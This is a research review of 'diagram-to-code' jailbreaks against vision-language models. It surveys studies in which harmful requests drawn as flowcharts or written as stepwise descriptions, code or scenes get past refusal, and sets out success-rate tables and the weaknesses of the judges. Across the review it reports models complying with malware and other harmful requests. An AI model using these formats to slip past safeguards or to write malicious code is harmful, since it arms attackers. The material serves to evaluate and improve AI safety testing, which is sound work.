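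The general tendency towards refusal that D'Incà and colleagues found in image vectors may not be connected with this. It was strongest in a small version of Gemma 3. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured a rise of only 7 points in a larger version and no rise in three other open models, two of which showed the opposite effect.

This extra caution may offer little protection against diagram-to-code attacks, because the text in these attacks sounds neutral. The caution mainly affected requests whose text already sounded sensitive, while three of the four models in the table treated neutral text almost the same with or without a picture. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) discusses why an unrelated harmful scene might make a model less willing to comply, though it doesn't test the cause. A flowchart contains no scene, so in a sense the picture is neutral too.

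### Whether step-by-step logic hides harm

The third premise is about how a request describes a program, and it would apply even without an image. A request for the program that adds up even numbers can name the task ("add up the even numbers in this list"), list the steps (set a total to 0, take a number, check whether it is even, and so on), or include the finished Python. A flowchart also lists steps, so if models refuse step-by-step requests less often, a diagram may pass for reasons unrelated to vision.

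*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) compared three prompt formats on code-interpreter agents, which write code and then run it. Its 54,000 tests covered 25 risky scenarios, two agents and six models, and ran in an isolated environment. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect on that environment, such as changing a file. The success rate was 62.5% for stepwise descriptions, 55.6% for plain requests and 48.4% for code snippets.

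Those averages cover four kinds of attack, and three of them plant the harmful content somewhere other than the user's message, for example in a tool's output. The remaining kind, in which the user's own message contains the content, is closest to a diagram-to-code attack:

| Format of the user's request | Successful | Refused | Attempted without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.0% | 13.8% | 27.2% |
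| Stepwise description | 75.5% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| Code snippet | 54.1% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

(The last column is the remainder after the other two.)

Stepwise descriptions succeeded 16.5 points more often than plain requests, but the agents refused them only 3.1 points less often, so most of the gain came from attempts that would otherwise have failed without being refused. This is probably because detailed steps help a model write a program that works, which supports the fourth premise more than the third. The descriptions in *CIBER* are unlikely to have hidden much anyway, since the example that Ba and colleagues give states the goal before listing the steps. A flowchart without a title would omit the goal, so it could show fewer signs of harm than these descriptions.

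Code snippets and text descriptions differ more clearly in how often they are refused, but part of that difference comes from software outside the model. One of the two agents, OpenCodeInterpreter, has a filter that scans code for forbidden constructs before running it. It refused about 37.5% of direct requests given as snippets and 14.6% of those given as descriptions. Ba and colleagues attribute this gap to the filter. They suggest that a model given finished code tends to copy it, including the forbidden parts, while a model given a description may write an equivalent program that the filter doesn't recognise. They also framed the snippets differently from the descriptions, which may have affected the results.

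Not all models followed the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo was most vulnerable to finished code, with a 90% attack success rate on direct requests. GPT-5-mini refused code less often than it refused plain requests, and Ba and colleagues suspect it was trying to repair the harmful code instead of recognising it as harmful.

The agents resisted scenarios with openly destructive operations, such as deleting files, much better than ones that resemble ordinary work, such as reading a sensitive file. This difference is better support for the third premise. Refusal seems to depend partly on whether a request looks dangerous, and many steps in a flowchart look routine.

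The type of output a user asks for may also matter. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images, one asking for an answer in words and the other asking the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. On average across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the second kind, depending on the type of harm. Code is also a structured output that other software can use, so models might refuse requests for it less often too, but the comparison is loose and nobody has shown this for code.

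Shayegani and colleagues also found that training can narrow the gap. After they fine-tuned two of the models on examples that included refusals of this kind, refusal of harmful marking requests rose by 64 to 85 points even on a type of harm left out of the training. Later models may therefore lack this kind of weakness if developers train against it.

For diagrams, *CIBER* raises a problem of attribution. Suppose a flowchart succeeds more often than a request that names the same program. Part of the difference may come from describing the program in steps, and only the rest from the image. If R stands for the success rate, the total difference is

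$$R_{\text{diagram}} - R_{\text{named}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{diagram}} - R_{\text{transcription}})}_{\text{modality effect}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{transcription}} - R_{\text{named}})}_{\text{effect of the description}}$$

The modality effect is the difference in outcome between a diagram and its text transcription, all else equal. If a request that named the malicious program succeeded 10% of the time, the transcription 25% and the diagram 30%, the image would account for only 5 of the 20 points between the named request and the diagram. The effect could also be negative, for instance if the model read the text more accurately than the picture.

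Separating the two effects requires a transcription of every diagram. *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* (2024), an early study of flowcharts, lists the relation between its flowcharts and the corresponding text as an open question and describes its set of 70 images as insufficient.

### Whether the model can rebuild the program

The fourth premise has the most direct support, because models from 2024 already wrote correct programs for most of the clean flowcharts in harmless benchmarks. Other systems handle less tidy diagrams. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes Img2UML, which converts hand-drawn class diagrams into a formal text notation, and MDCAgent, which implements a model from its architecture diagram in a research paper.

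This premise is weaker when models read diagrams poorly. Azulay and colleagues saw a similar problem with other kinds of image. One of their four methods did worse as an image than as text on all five models that had results for both. They attribute this to the images being more ambiguous, and the models misunderstood the images more often than the text. They warn that such failures may reflect limited visual reasoning rather than safety, in which case the attacks could become more effective as models improve.

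As models improve, better safety training makes them less likely to comply, but better diagram reading makes their code more likely to work when they do. A low attack success rate on an older model could result from either refusals or misread diagrams, so it is a poor guide to how a newer model will respond.

The third and fourth premises are also in some tension. To rebuild a program reliably, a model has to work out how the steps fit together, which could also reveal that the program is harmful. For example, a model that recognises a familiar type of malware from a few boxes can fill in missing details, but it also has good grounds to refuse. The attack works best when the model understands the steps well enough to implement them but does not recognise their purpose. This may be common with dual-use code, because the diagram may not show what the code is for.

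### Evidence from code and from other harms

The evidence for the four premises comes from quite different tasks:

| Premise | Measured for code? | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A text check does not see the image | No test needed, as it follows from the definition | How well checks work on words or logic extracted from diagrams of malicious code |
| Refusal transfers only partly to images | Hardly | That results on general harmful requests and scenes also apply to program logic |
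| Stepwise logic shows fewer signs of harm | Yes, but only in text | That a drawing of the steps has the same effect as a written list |
| The model can rebuild the program | Yes, from diagrams, but only for harmless programs | That models do as well with malicious programs |

The entry "hardly" refers to *FigStep*, which included malware generation among its topics. On one version of MiniGPT-4, 86% of the malware questions produced a harmful reply. But the images contained written requests rather than program logic, and the reviewers judged whether a reply was prohibited without assessing whether any code in it ran.

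## What safety tests with flowcharts have found

Researchers have tested vision-language models with harmful flowcharts since 2024. In several tests, a drawing of a harmful procedure got past the model's safeguards when a written version did not. But in nearly all the tests, researchers asked the model for instructions in prose, so the results show whether it will explain a harmful diagram, not whether it can turn one into a working program.

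### The 2024 study

*Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* started from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. The researchers picked 70 from ten categories, and two doctoral students in computing drew a flowchart for each by hand. An image generator, SDXL, produced a second set covering all 520 requests. The researchers gave the models every picture with the same neutral prompt for a fuller account of the process.

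The flowcharts were outlines, so the model had to supply much of the harmful detail itself, unlike in a diagram-to-code attack. The judge was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained on human judgments of jailbreak replies.

| Model | Hand-made flowcharts (70) | Machine-made, same 70 requests | Machine-made, all 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 17.1% | 19.6% |
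| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 84.3% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 80.0% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4V | 70.0% | 28.6% | 30.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 70.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 17.1% | 12.9% | 12.5% |

The large gap between the two sets is probably because the hand-made flowcharts conveyed the requests better. The researchers had GPT-4V rate how well each image matched its request from 1 to 10, and the hand-made flowcharts scored far higher. The low rates on the machine-made set are therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model can't act on a request that the picture doesn't convey.

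The study suggests that GPT-4o and GPT-4V were especially vulnerable because they understand images better. That fits GPT-4o, but GPT-4V was less vulnerable than both MiniCPM models and only as vulnerable as LLaVA-1.6. The explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 better, which had the lowest score. It gave harmful replies to 12 of the hand-made flowcharts and 9 of the matching machine-made ones, as one might expect if it understood little of either.

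The first version of the study also included 70 control images that contained only the written request. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4V gave a harmful reply to any of them. Drawing the request as a flowchart raised the number of harmful replies from GPT-4o from 0 to 65 out of 70. Li and colleagues similarly found that written words in an image trigger refusal more reliably than harmful scenes do.

However, the question beside these images was about a process, and a single sentence doesn't show one, so a model could have described the picture harmlessly without refusing anything. The result may also depend on the exact set-up, because Gong and colleagues obtained harmful replies from GPT-4o for 48% of the requests they put into pictures as text. The revised version of the 2024 study omits the control.

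### What 70 images can establish

With 70 images, chance alone can shift a success rate by several points. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying rates that are compatible with an observed count. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For GPT-4V, p̂ is 49/70, or 0.7, and the formula gives (0.727 ± 0.111)/1.055, or about 58% to 79%. The same calculation works for the other counts:

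| Test | Harmful replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, hand-made flowcharts | 49 of 70 | 58% to 79% |
| GPT-4o, hand-made flowcharts | 65 of 70 | 84% to 97% |
| GPT-4V, machine-made flowcharts | 20 of 70 | 19% to 40% |
| GPT-4o, machine-made flowcharts | 12 of 70 | 10% to 28% |
| Either model, written request in an image | 0 of 70 | 0% to 5% |

The intervals for the hand-made flowcharts don't overlap, so GPT-4o was very probably more vulnerable than GPT-4V to flowcharts of this kind. The sample is also large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the flowcharts and the written requests.

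The researchers chose the requests and two students decided how to draw them, so the images are not the random sample of all relevant flowcharts that the formula assumes. Another set of drawings can give a rate far outside the interval, as the machine-made flowcharts did for the same 70 requests. Which of the two models is more vulnerable also depends on the images. GPT-4V was more vulnerable on the machine-made flowcharts, and the difference across all 520 requests is too large to attribute to chance. More flowcharts by the same two students would narrow the interval but would not show how the models respond to flowcharts drawn by someone else.

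The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct. If seven of the 65 GPT-4o replies that the classifier counted as harmful were not, the true count would be 58 of 70, or 83%, which is below the lower limit. Other scoring rules can produce much larger errors. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attacks on successive versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success overstated the harmful success rate by a factor of 2 to 3, and by a factor of 6 to 16 when the researchers transferred attacks from one generation to another.

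This problem affects jailbreak testing in general. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a proposed standard test from an industry consortium, includes among its aims separating a system's robustness from variation between evaluators. A useful check on the 2024 study would be to have people or a second classifier score the same replies. The models and images would stay the same, so any change in the rates would come from the judge.

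### Flowcharts in other languages

*Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* used only English but warned that the same flowchart could have a different effect in another language. In *MLingualFC*, Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested harmful flowcharts in Hindi, Punjabi, Spanish, Romanian and German, with English for comparison. The steps ran across the page, down it or along a winding path. They tested the flowcharts on Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-4 and Pangea, an open model built for 39 languages.

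Success rates were high in the languages that use the Latin alphabet and much lower in Punjabi. They varied by model in Hindi.

Makwana and colleagues also tested two versions without a picture, one that gave the model the steps as text and one that gave only the harmful request. In most languages, both versions succeeded much less often than the flowchart on all three models. Comparing the flowchart with the text steps comes close to measuring the modality effect, since only the format changes. This comparison is therefore better evidence that a drawing can weaken refusal than the 2024 control, which replaced the whole procedure with a single sentence.

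In one Romanian example, Qwen2.5-VL refused a harmful request when it received the steps as text but answered when it received them as a flowchart. Some replies to flowcharts began with a refusal but then provided the harmful content, so a judge that only looked for an opening refusal would count them as safe.

Li and colleagues found a related weakness in a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. It refused 90.7% of harmful written requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful image attached. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it explicitly referred to the image first.

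Smaller differences within *MLingualFC* deserve less weight. Changing the number of steps affected Qwen2.5-VL's results in different directions depending on the layout. For one layout in English, the change was 8 percentage points, which is only about four images if, as the reported percentages suggest, there were about 50 images per language and layout.

### Refusal and incomprehension

In Hindi and Punjabi, however, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea succeeded more often when the request was written as text than when it was shown as a flowchart. If strong safety training explained the low rates on flowcharts, it should have stopped the written requests too. Makwana and colleagues conclude that these models had trouble reading the flowcharts.

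Their examples from Qwen2.5-VL support this. The model recognised the danger and refused when it received a request about explosives with the steps written in Hindi. When it received the same steps as a flowchart, it wrote a plan for preparing for exams. It explained how to work with bamboo in response to a second layout, and gave another unrelated reply to a third. All three replies lowered the attack success rate because they were harmless, although the model hadn't refused any of the flowchart requests.

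Native speakers also scored some of the replies for harmfulness. Their scores give the following attack success rates:

| Model and language | Horizontal | Vertical | Winding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, Hindi | 72.00% | 58.00% | 68.00% |
| Gemma-4, Punjabi | 0% | 2.12% | 8.5% |
| Pangea, Hindi | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangea, Punjabi | 0% | 2.13% | 2.13% |

The automatic judge's rates matched the native speakers' for Pangea and differed by 1 to 6 points for Gemma-4, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to the automatic judge's errors in Hindi or Punjabi.

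Gemma-4's results suggest that its reading ability varies by script. It complied with most of the Hindi flowcharts but almost none of the Punjabi ones, and safety training seems unlikely to work so much better in Punjabi. The evidence for this model is less direct, though, because success rose with written steps only on Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea.

An unfamiliar script can lower a model's performance even when the language stays the same. In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) gave ten vision-language models the same 1,000 tasks in each of three scripts used for Punjabi (Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Roman). Accuracy differed by up to 16% between scripts. That gap is smaller than the one between Gemma-4's Hindi and Punjabi results, and the tasks didn't test whether models could read flowcharts.

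A low attack success rate is therefore ambiguous. If a misread diagram never leads to the harmful output, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{reads})$$

Two models with very different safety training can have the same score, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Reads the diagram | Complies after reading it | Attack success rate | Rate if it read every diagram |
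|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Model A looks as safe as model B only because it reads so few diagrams. If its developer improved only its vision, the attack success rate could rise tenfold.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of safety in vision-language models, addresses part of this problem by judging each reply twice. One judgement is whether the reply shows awareness of the specific hazard, and the other is whether it withholds the requested help. Together they give four outcomes:

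| | Withheld help | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Missed the hazard | Blind refusal | Deflection |

The study's safety measure for explicit harm counts only genuine refusals. An ordinary judge may rate a blind refusal as safe, but such a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized the danger. The exam plan from the Hindi flowchart would be a deflection, since the model missed the hazard and responded to a request that the flowchart didn't contain.

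For diagram-to-code attacks, testers also need to know whether the model read the diagram correctly, which these categories don't record. A model that turns a malicious flowchart into a working program without noticing its purpose has missed the hazard and answered. It would therefore fall into the same category as the exam plan, even though the program is exactly what the attacker wanted and the exam plan is useless to them.

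*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) separately tests whether a model can copy out an instruction hidden in an image of a document, identify what it asks for, and carry it out. For two kinds of instruction, Gemini copied and identified more than 90% but carried out far fewer. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half and carried out none. Failure to read the instructions therefore can't explain most of Gemini's failures to carry them out, or many of GPT-5-nano's.

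Qwen carried out a third kind of instruction on most images, even though it was only moderately accurate at identifying what the instruction asked for. A model can thus act on an image that it fails to describe correctly, so a tester who relies only on its description may underestimate how much of the image the model can interpret.

A tester could also check the model with a harmless diagram, such as the flowchart that adds up even numbers, by labeling it in Punjabi and running the resulting program. If the program is wrong, the model's failure to follow harmful Punjabi flowcharts is very weak evidence about its safety. If the program works, refusal becomes a more plausible explanation for that failure.

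### Harmful prose and working programs

These studies also have limited relevance to malicious code because of how they measure success. A judge usually reads the reply and decides whether it contains harmful instructions. The judge could easily accept an explanation that swaps two branches, but the same mistake in a program would show up as soon as someone ran it.

Prose tests could overstate the success of diagram-to-code attacks, because a vague or faulty reply may still count as a success. They could also understate it, because many AdvBench requests name an obvious crime, while a program flowchart may not.

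Results from 2025 have the same limitation. In *FC-Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested harmful flowcharts based on 50 requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. They report success rates from 4% on Claude 3.5 to 94% on Gemini 1.5, and found that one defence greatly reduced these rates but somewhat impaired ordinary use. In *PiCo*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report average success rates of 84.13% on Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and 52.66% on GPT-4o for images in a programming context, but none of their five categories of harm concerns malicious code.

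### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these studies, but they aren't always safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports an attack success rate of 33.7% for Gemma 3, which was higher than Gemma 2's in every repetition, and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first in the family to accept images, and the study suggests that adding vision may have disrupted earlier safety training. It doesn't establish this, and Gemma 4's rate was lower even though it also accepts images.

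With Hindi flowcharts, 58% to 72% of the attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded, despite its low overall attack success rate in the other study. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a good score on one type of attack can't replace a test with diagrams.

Large benchmarks often leave out flowcharts. *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested 13 attack methods on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but none of the methods uses flowcharts. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single text prompts with text replies. In *PHANTOM*, however, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tested a collection of 47,524 attacks, including 8,267 flowchart samples, on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

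For models from late 2026, the available evidence comes from images other than flowcharts. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests agents against social engineering, in which an attacker tries to trick the agent into doing something harmful. In one experiment, the researchers ran 86 scenarios on seven models, once with the attacker's multimodal material, such as images, and once without it.

| Model | Attack success without the material | Attack success with it |
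|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.1% | 59.5% |

All three models were more vulnerable when the attacker could use the material. But removing it also removed whatever information it contained, so the test didn't compare a picture with its transcription. The attack may have worked better only because the attacker had more evidence to offer. These results show that recent models still have weaknesses when attacks include more than text, but they don't show how the models would respond to a malicious flowchart.

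*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, comes closer to isolating the effect of the picture because it replaces images with text descriptions. This raised the safety scores of 14 of the 16 models and left GPT-6 Sol's unchanged. The average gain was 16.67 points for large open-weight models and 4.71 for proprietary ones. The study suggests that part of the models' difficulty is extracting the relevant evidence from images.

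This result may not carry over to malicious flowcharts. A model that misreads an everyday picture may overlook a hazard and give unsafe advice, but one that misreads a flowchart is more likely to write a program that doesn't work.

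## How requests for malicious code are tested, and what is missing for diagrams

A test of diagram-to-code attacks has to check whether the program works as well as whether the model will write it, because a model that misreads a flowchart tends to produce a program that doesn't work. Few tests of requests for malicious code check both. Most use only text, and those that include images mainly use images of words or scenes instead of diagrams.

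### RMCBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench*, which they describe as the first benchmark of how well language models resist requests for malicious code. They collected 392 GitHub repositories related to malware, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code does, and checked the summaries by hand. From this material they wrote 282 requests that describe a malicious program in words. Another 191 requests supply existing malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The 473 requests cover 11 types of malicious code, including ransomware, spyware and phishing.

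Some descriptions contain a word from a list of 83 malicious keywords, such as "virus" or "attack". Others describe what the program does without these words. The rest combine a keyword-free description with a jailbreak text from a public website.

| Request | Number | Average refusal rate of 11 models | Refusal rate of ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with malicious keywords | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
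| Description without them | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| Description without them, plus a jailbreak text | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Code to complete | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Code to translate | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |

Descriptions without keywords most resemble the boxes of a flowchart, and the models refused them less than half as often as descriptions with keywords. This fits the idea that plainly worded logic shows fewer signs of harm. But Chen and colleagues sorted a single pool of descriptions by whether they contained a keyword, so the two groups describe different programs. Some of the gap may come from the programs rather than the wording.

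Adding a jailbreak text made six of the 11 models refuse more often, perhaps because the text looked suspicious. The jailbreak texts mostly targeted ChatGPT, and ChatGPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4.00% when they were added.

The translation requests resemble diagram-to-code generation because the model receives a complete specification and only has to change its form. The models refused these requests least, even though the requests contained the malicious code. Chen and colleagues suggest that models pay less attention to harm when the input is code. A model that complies with "turn this flowchart into Python" may likewise be treating the request as translation, in which case it would also comply with a text version of the flowchart. Researchers who only compared the flowchart with a plain request would then wrongly attribute the compliance to the image.

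ChatGPT-4 judged the 5,203 replies, sorting them into refusals, harmful replies and unclear ones. A harmful reply did not have to contain a program, since guidance on how to write one also counted. Two of the researchers checked 269 of the verdicts:

| Human verdict | Replies | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful | 171 | 168 |
| Unclear | 38 | 9 |

The study reports a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but the judge's labels matched the researchers' on only 237 of the 269 replies, or 88%. Nearly all the errors were unclear replies that the judge labelled harmful, some of which contained only useless fragments of malicious code. Of the 195 replies that the judge labelled harmful, 27 (about 14%) were not harmful according to the researchers. The refusal rate is much less affected by this problem, so Chen and colleagues use it as their main measure.

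This type of error could be more common with diagrams, because a model that misreads one can produce code that looks malicious but doesn't work. The RMCBench rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest model tested was from 2024.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

RMCBench now has many successors. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 requests. They warn against comparing refusal rates between collections, because both the requests and the methods of labeling replies differ. None of the thirteen reports a standard agreement statistic for how consistently several judges label the same replies as refusals.

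In *Code as a Weapon*, the same two researchers combined eight of these collections into a bank of 6,675 requests. Five language models from different companies labelled each one as a request for executable code or for knowledge, and each request got the label that at least three of them chose. This gave 4,748 requests for code, 1,923 for knowledge and four undecided. At least four of the five models agreed on 95% of the requests.

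To measure agreement beyond what chance would produce, they used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of pairs of judges who agree on a request, averaged over all requests, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. The value for the whole bank was 0.767, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

Kappa is misleading when nearly every request has the same label. On the RMCBench requests, 97.5% of pairs of judges agreed, but the judges labelled almost everything as code, so chance would produce about the same agreement. Kappa was −0.012, which wrongly suggests that the judges were guessing. A collection of diagram-to-code attacks would have the same problem, since all of its requests are for code. For such collections, *Code as a Weapon* recommends reporting the observed agreement as well as kappa,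 or instead of it.

The labels seem fairly robust. An earlier panel of five different models had labelled 3,133 of the requests, and the two panels agreed on 94.45% of them. But the labels were not compared with human labels, so the panels could share the same mistakes.

*Code as a Weapon* provides requests for testing models but doesn't report how models respond to them. It distinguishes requests for malicious code from requests for harmful knowledge, and that distinction could matter a great deal. In unpublished work using requests from the smaller bank in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody found that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If this result holds up, the flowchart studies may underestimate how often models comply when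 a diagram is used to request code, because those studies mostly asked for explanations in prose.

One of the judges used to build the larger bank, an open OpenAI model, returned no label for 123 requests. The company hosting the model had apparently blocked them before they reached it. Most of them (115) came from AdvBench, whose requests often name an obvious crime. A tester using a model through this company could mistake the company's blocks for the model's own refusals. If the company's filter reads only text, this would distort a comparison between text and diagrams.

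### Tests that run the code

Some of the collections that Young and Moody reviewed measure more than whether a model refuses. MalwareBench grades replies on a four-level scale, from irrelevant to fully realised malicious code. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time. A scale like this separates vague answers from detailed ones, but a detailed program can still fail when run.

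RedCode includes 160 requests for harmful software and scores the resulting code with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. These scans are only indirect evidence that a program works, because a scanner may flag a broken program that contains a familiar pattern and miss a working one that is new.

JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, checks replies in four stages: whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code has valid syntax, and whether it runs. One part of the test reuses the 182 RMCBench descriptions that have no jailbreak text. On average, the agents accepted 61% of these attacks, and 27% produced code that ran from start to finish. If both figures are shares of all the attacks, fewer than half of the accepted requests led to code that ran. Even code that runs may not follow the requested logic, since a program with two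 branches swapped also runs.

None of the thirteen collections delivers its requests as images, partly because Young and Moody's review excluded multimodal tests that fell outside executable code. Tests with images have mostly developed separately, in work on the general safety of vision-language models.

### Moving words into pictures

*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) converts existing text requests into combinations of text and image. Its software shortens long requests, picks out the terms that make a request harmful, and moves those terms into a list in an image. Two of the four converted sets of harmful requests concern cyberattacks. One, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, tests whether models will assist with an attack. The other tests the misuse of tools that run code.

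The four models tested, two versions each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, refused fewer requests in the converted form. The results for each set appear only in charts, but the effect was clearest for medical requests. It was smaller for the MITRE set because the models had refused few of those requests even as text.

The models also had trouble understanding the images, so a lower refusal rate does not always mean more harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 60% of text requests and answers the other 40%. When the requests are converted to images, it refuses 30%, answers 30% and misunderstands 40%. Its refusal rate has halved, and it refuses a smaller share of the requests it understands (50% instead of 60%), but it also gives fewer harmful answers (30% instead of 40%).

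Downer and colleagues could detect this problem because they also converted a set of harmless requests. The models had no reason to refuse these, and they understood almost all of them as text but noticeably fewer in converted form. However, the study counts every refusal as evidence that the model understood the request, so it wrongly counts a model that refuses without reading the image as having understood it.

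The method for detecting refusals is also crude, because it only searches replies for typical refusal phrases and words such as "illegal" and "unethical". It could count a reply as a refusal even if the model wrote the malicious code and then warned that using it is illegal. A human check found 93% of the refusal labels correct, but it covered replies across all the harmful sets, not just those about code.

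Text2VLM requests put a list of words in the image and leave the text to show how they fit together, whereas a diagram-to-code attack puts the structure in the image and almost no information in the text. The text in a Text2VLM request may also still look harmful. The conversion missed one or more harmful terms in 20 of the 80 requests that people checked, and the text in the published MITRE example still mentions malware.

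### The same harm in different forms

*UniSAFE*, the benchmark whose cases include screenshots of malicious code, is closer to a controlled comparison. It starts with descriptions of harmful results, 1,226 of them for text replies, and has several requests for each that combine text and images in different ways. Researchers can therefore compare forms of input while keeping the harm the same.

Thirteen models have results both for text requests and for the task called multimodal understanding, whose input includes an image:

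| Model | Attack success, text only | Attack success, multimodal understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 36.3% |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 5.3% |

Of the thirteen models, only GPT-5 did worse with images. Gemini 2.5 barely changed, and attacks on all eleven open models succeeded less often. The open models may have recognised the harm more easily, or they may have failed to understand the image. *UniSAFE* acknowledges that its risk scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and it adds a score that compares the judges' verdicts with the model's own assessment of its reply.

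These rates combine nine categories of harm, so they can't be read as results for malicious code. Three vision-language models judged the replies, and their average ratings correlated with human annotators' ratings (r = 0.962), but recognising a harmful reply is easier than determining whether a program works.

### Scenes and malware

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, do report results for malware separately. Their benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, pairs 400 questions with images of relevant scenes, and 110 of the pairs concern malware. They tested nine models:

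| Model | Malware | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 92.25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.55% | 58.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.82% | 34.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.36% | 81.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.45% | 31.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision | 25.45% | 15.00% |
| Average of all nine | 82.83% | 64.33% |

The three commercial models in the table resisted most other kinds of harm fairly well but did poorly on malware. None is its developer's strongest model. The poor malware results may be because questions about malware resemble ordinary technical questions, or because the judge classified technical answers as harmful too readily. It counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and at least 3 out of 5 for both detail and closeness to the original request. An explanation written for defenders might meet those thresholds.

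The rates also take the best of three attempts. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

If every question were equally difficult, GPT-5.6 Luna's 81.82% would correspond to a success rate of about 43% per attempt. Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable because an attacker can try again, but the resulting rates are not comparable with those from single-attempt tests.

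The scoring does not check whether code works. Replies were at most 1,024 tokens long, which is too short for many complete programs. Three people scored 50 replies from one model, and the judge agreed with the majority on 94% of them. This agreement supports only the judge's verdicts on harmfulness.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the picture itself made a difference. They used 50 of the pairs and kept the reworded question the same while changing the image:

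| Image | Qwen3-VL-8B complied | LLaVA-1.5-13B complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| One relevant object | 40% | 88% |
| Several relevant objects | 66% | 86% |
| Complete scene | 76% | 86% |

Both models complied much more often when given an image, whereas most models in *UniSAFE* did the opposite. Differences in study design may explain some of this contrast. The question in SceneSafetyBench relies on information in the scene, and the version without an image did not describe the scene in writing. Removing the image therefore also removed information, so the result is not a modality effect.

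Most of the images also don't resemble program diagrams, although one example shows a machine-learning workflow. Given that image, GPT-5.6 provided harmful guidance that it had refused to give from text alone. It replied with a set of instructions, so the example doesn't show whether it would turn the workflow into a program.

### The missing combination

Each part of a suitable test exists, but in different benchmarks:

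| Test | Image | Malicious code | Runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | None | All requests | No |
| JAWS-Bench | None | All requests | Yes |
| Text2VLM | Lists of words | Two of four harmful sets concern cyberattacks | No |
| UniSAFE | Various | Some requests | No |
| SceneSafetyBench | Mostly scenes | 110 of 400 pairs concern malware | No |
| Code-Vision | Flowcharts | None | Yes |

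None of these tests requests malicious code through diagrams and checks whether the resulting program works. The flowchart studies from 2024 onwards don't either, because they mostly evaluated prose responses.

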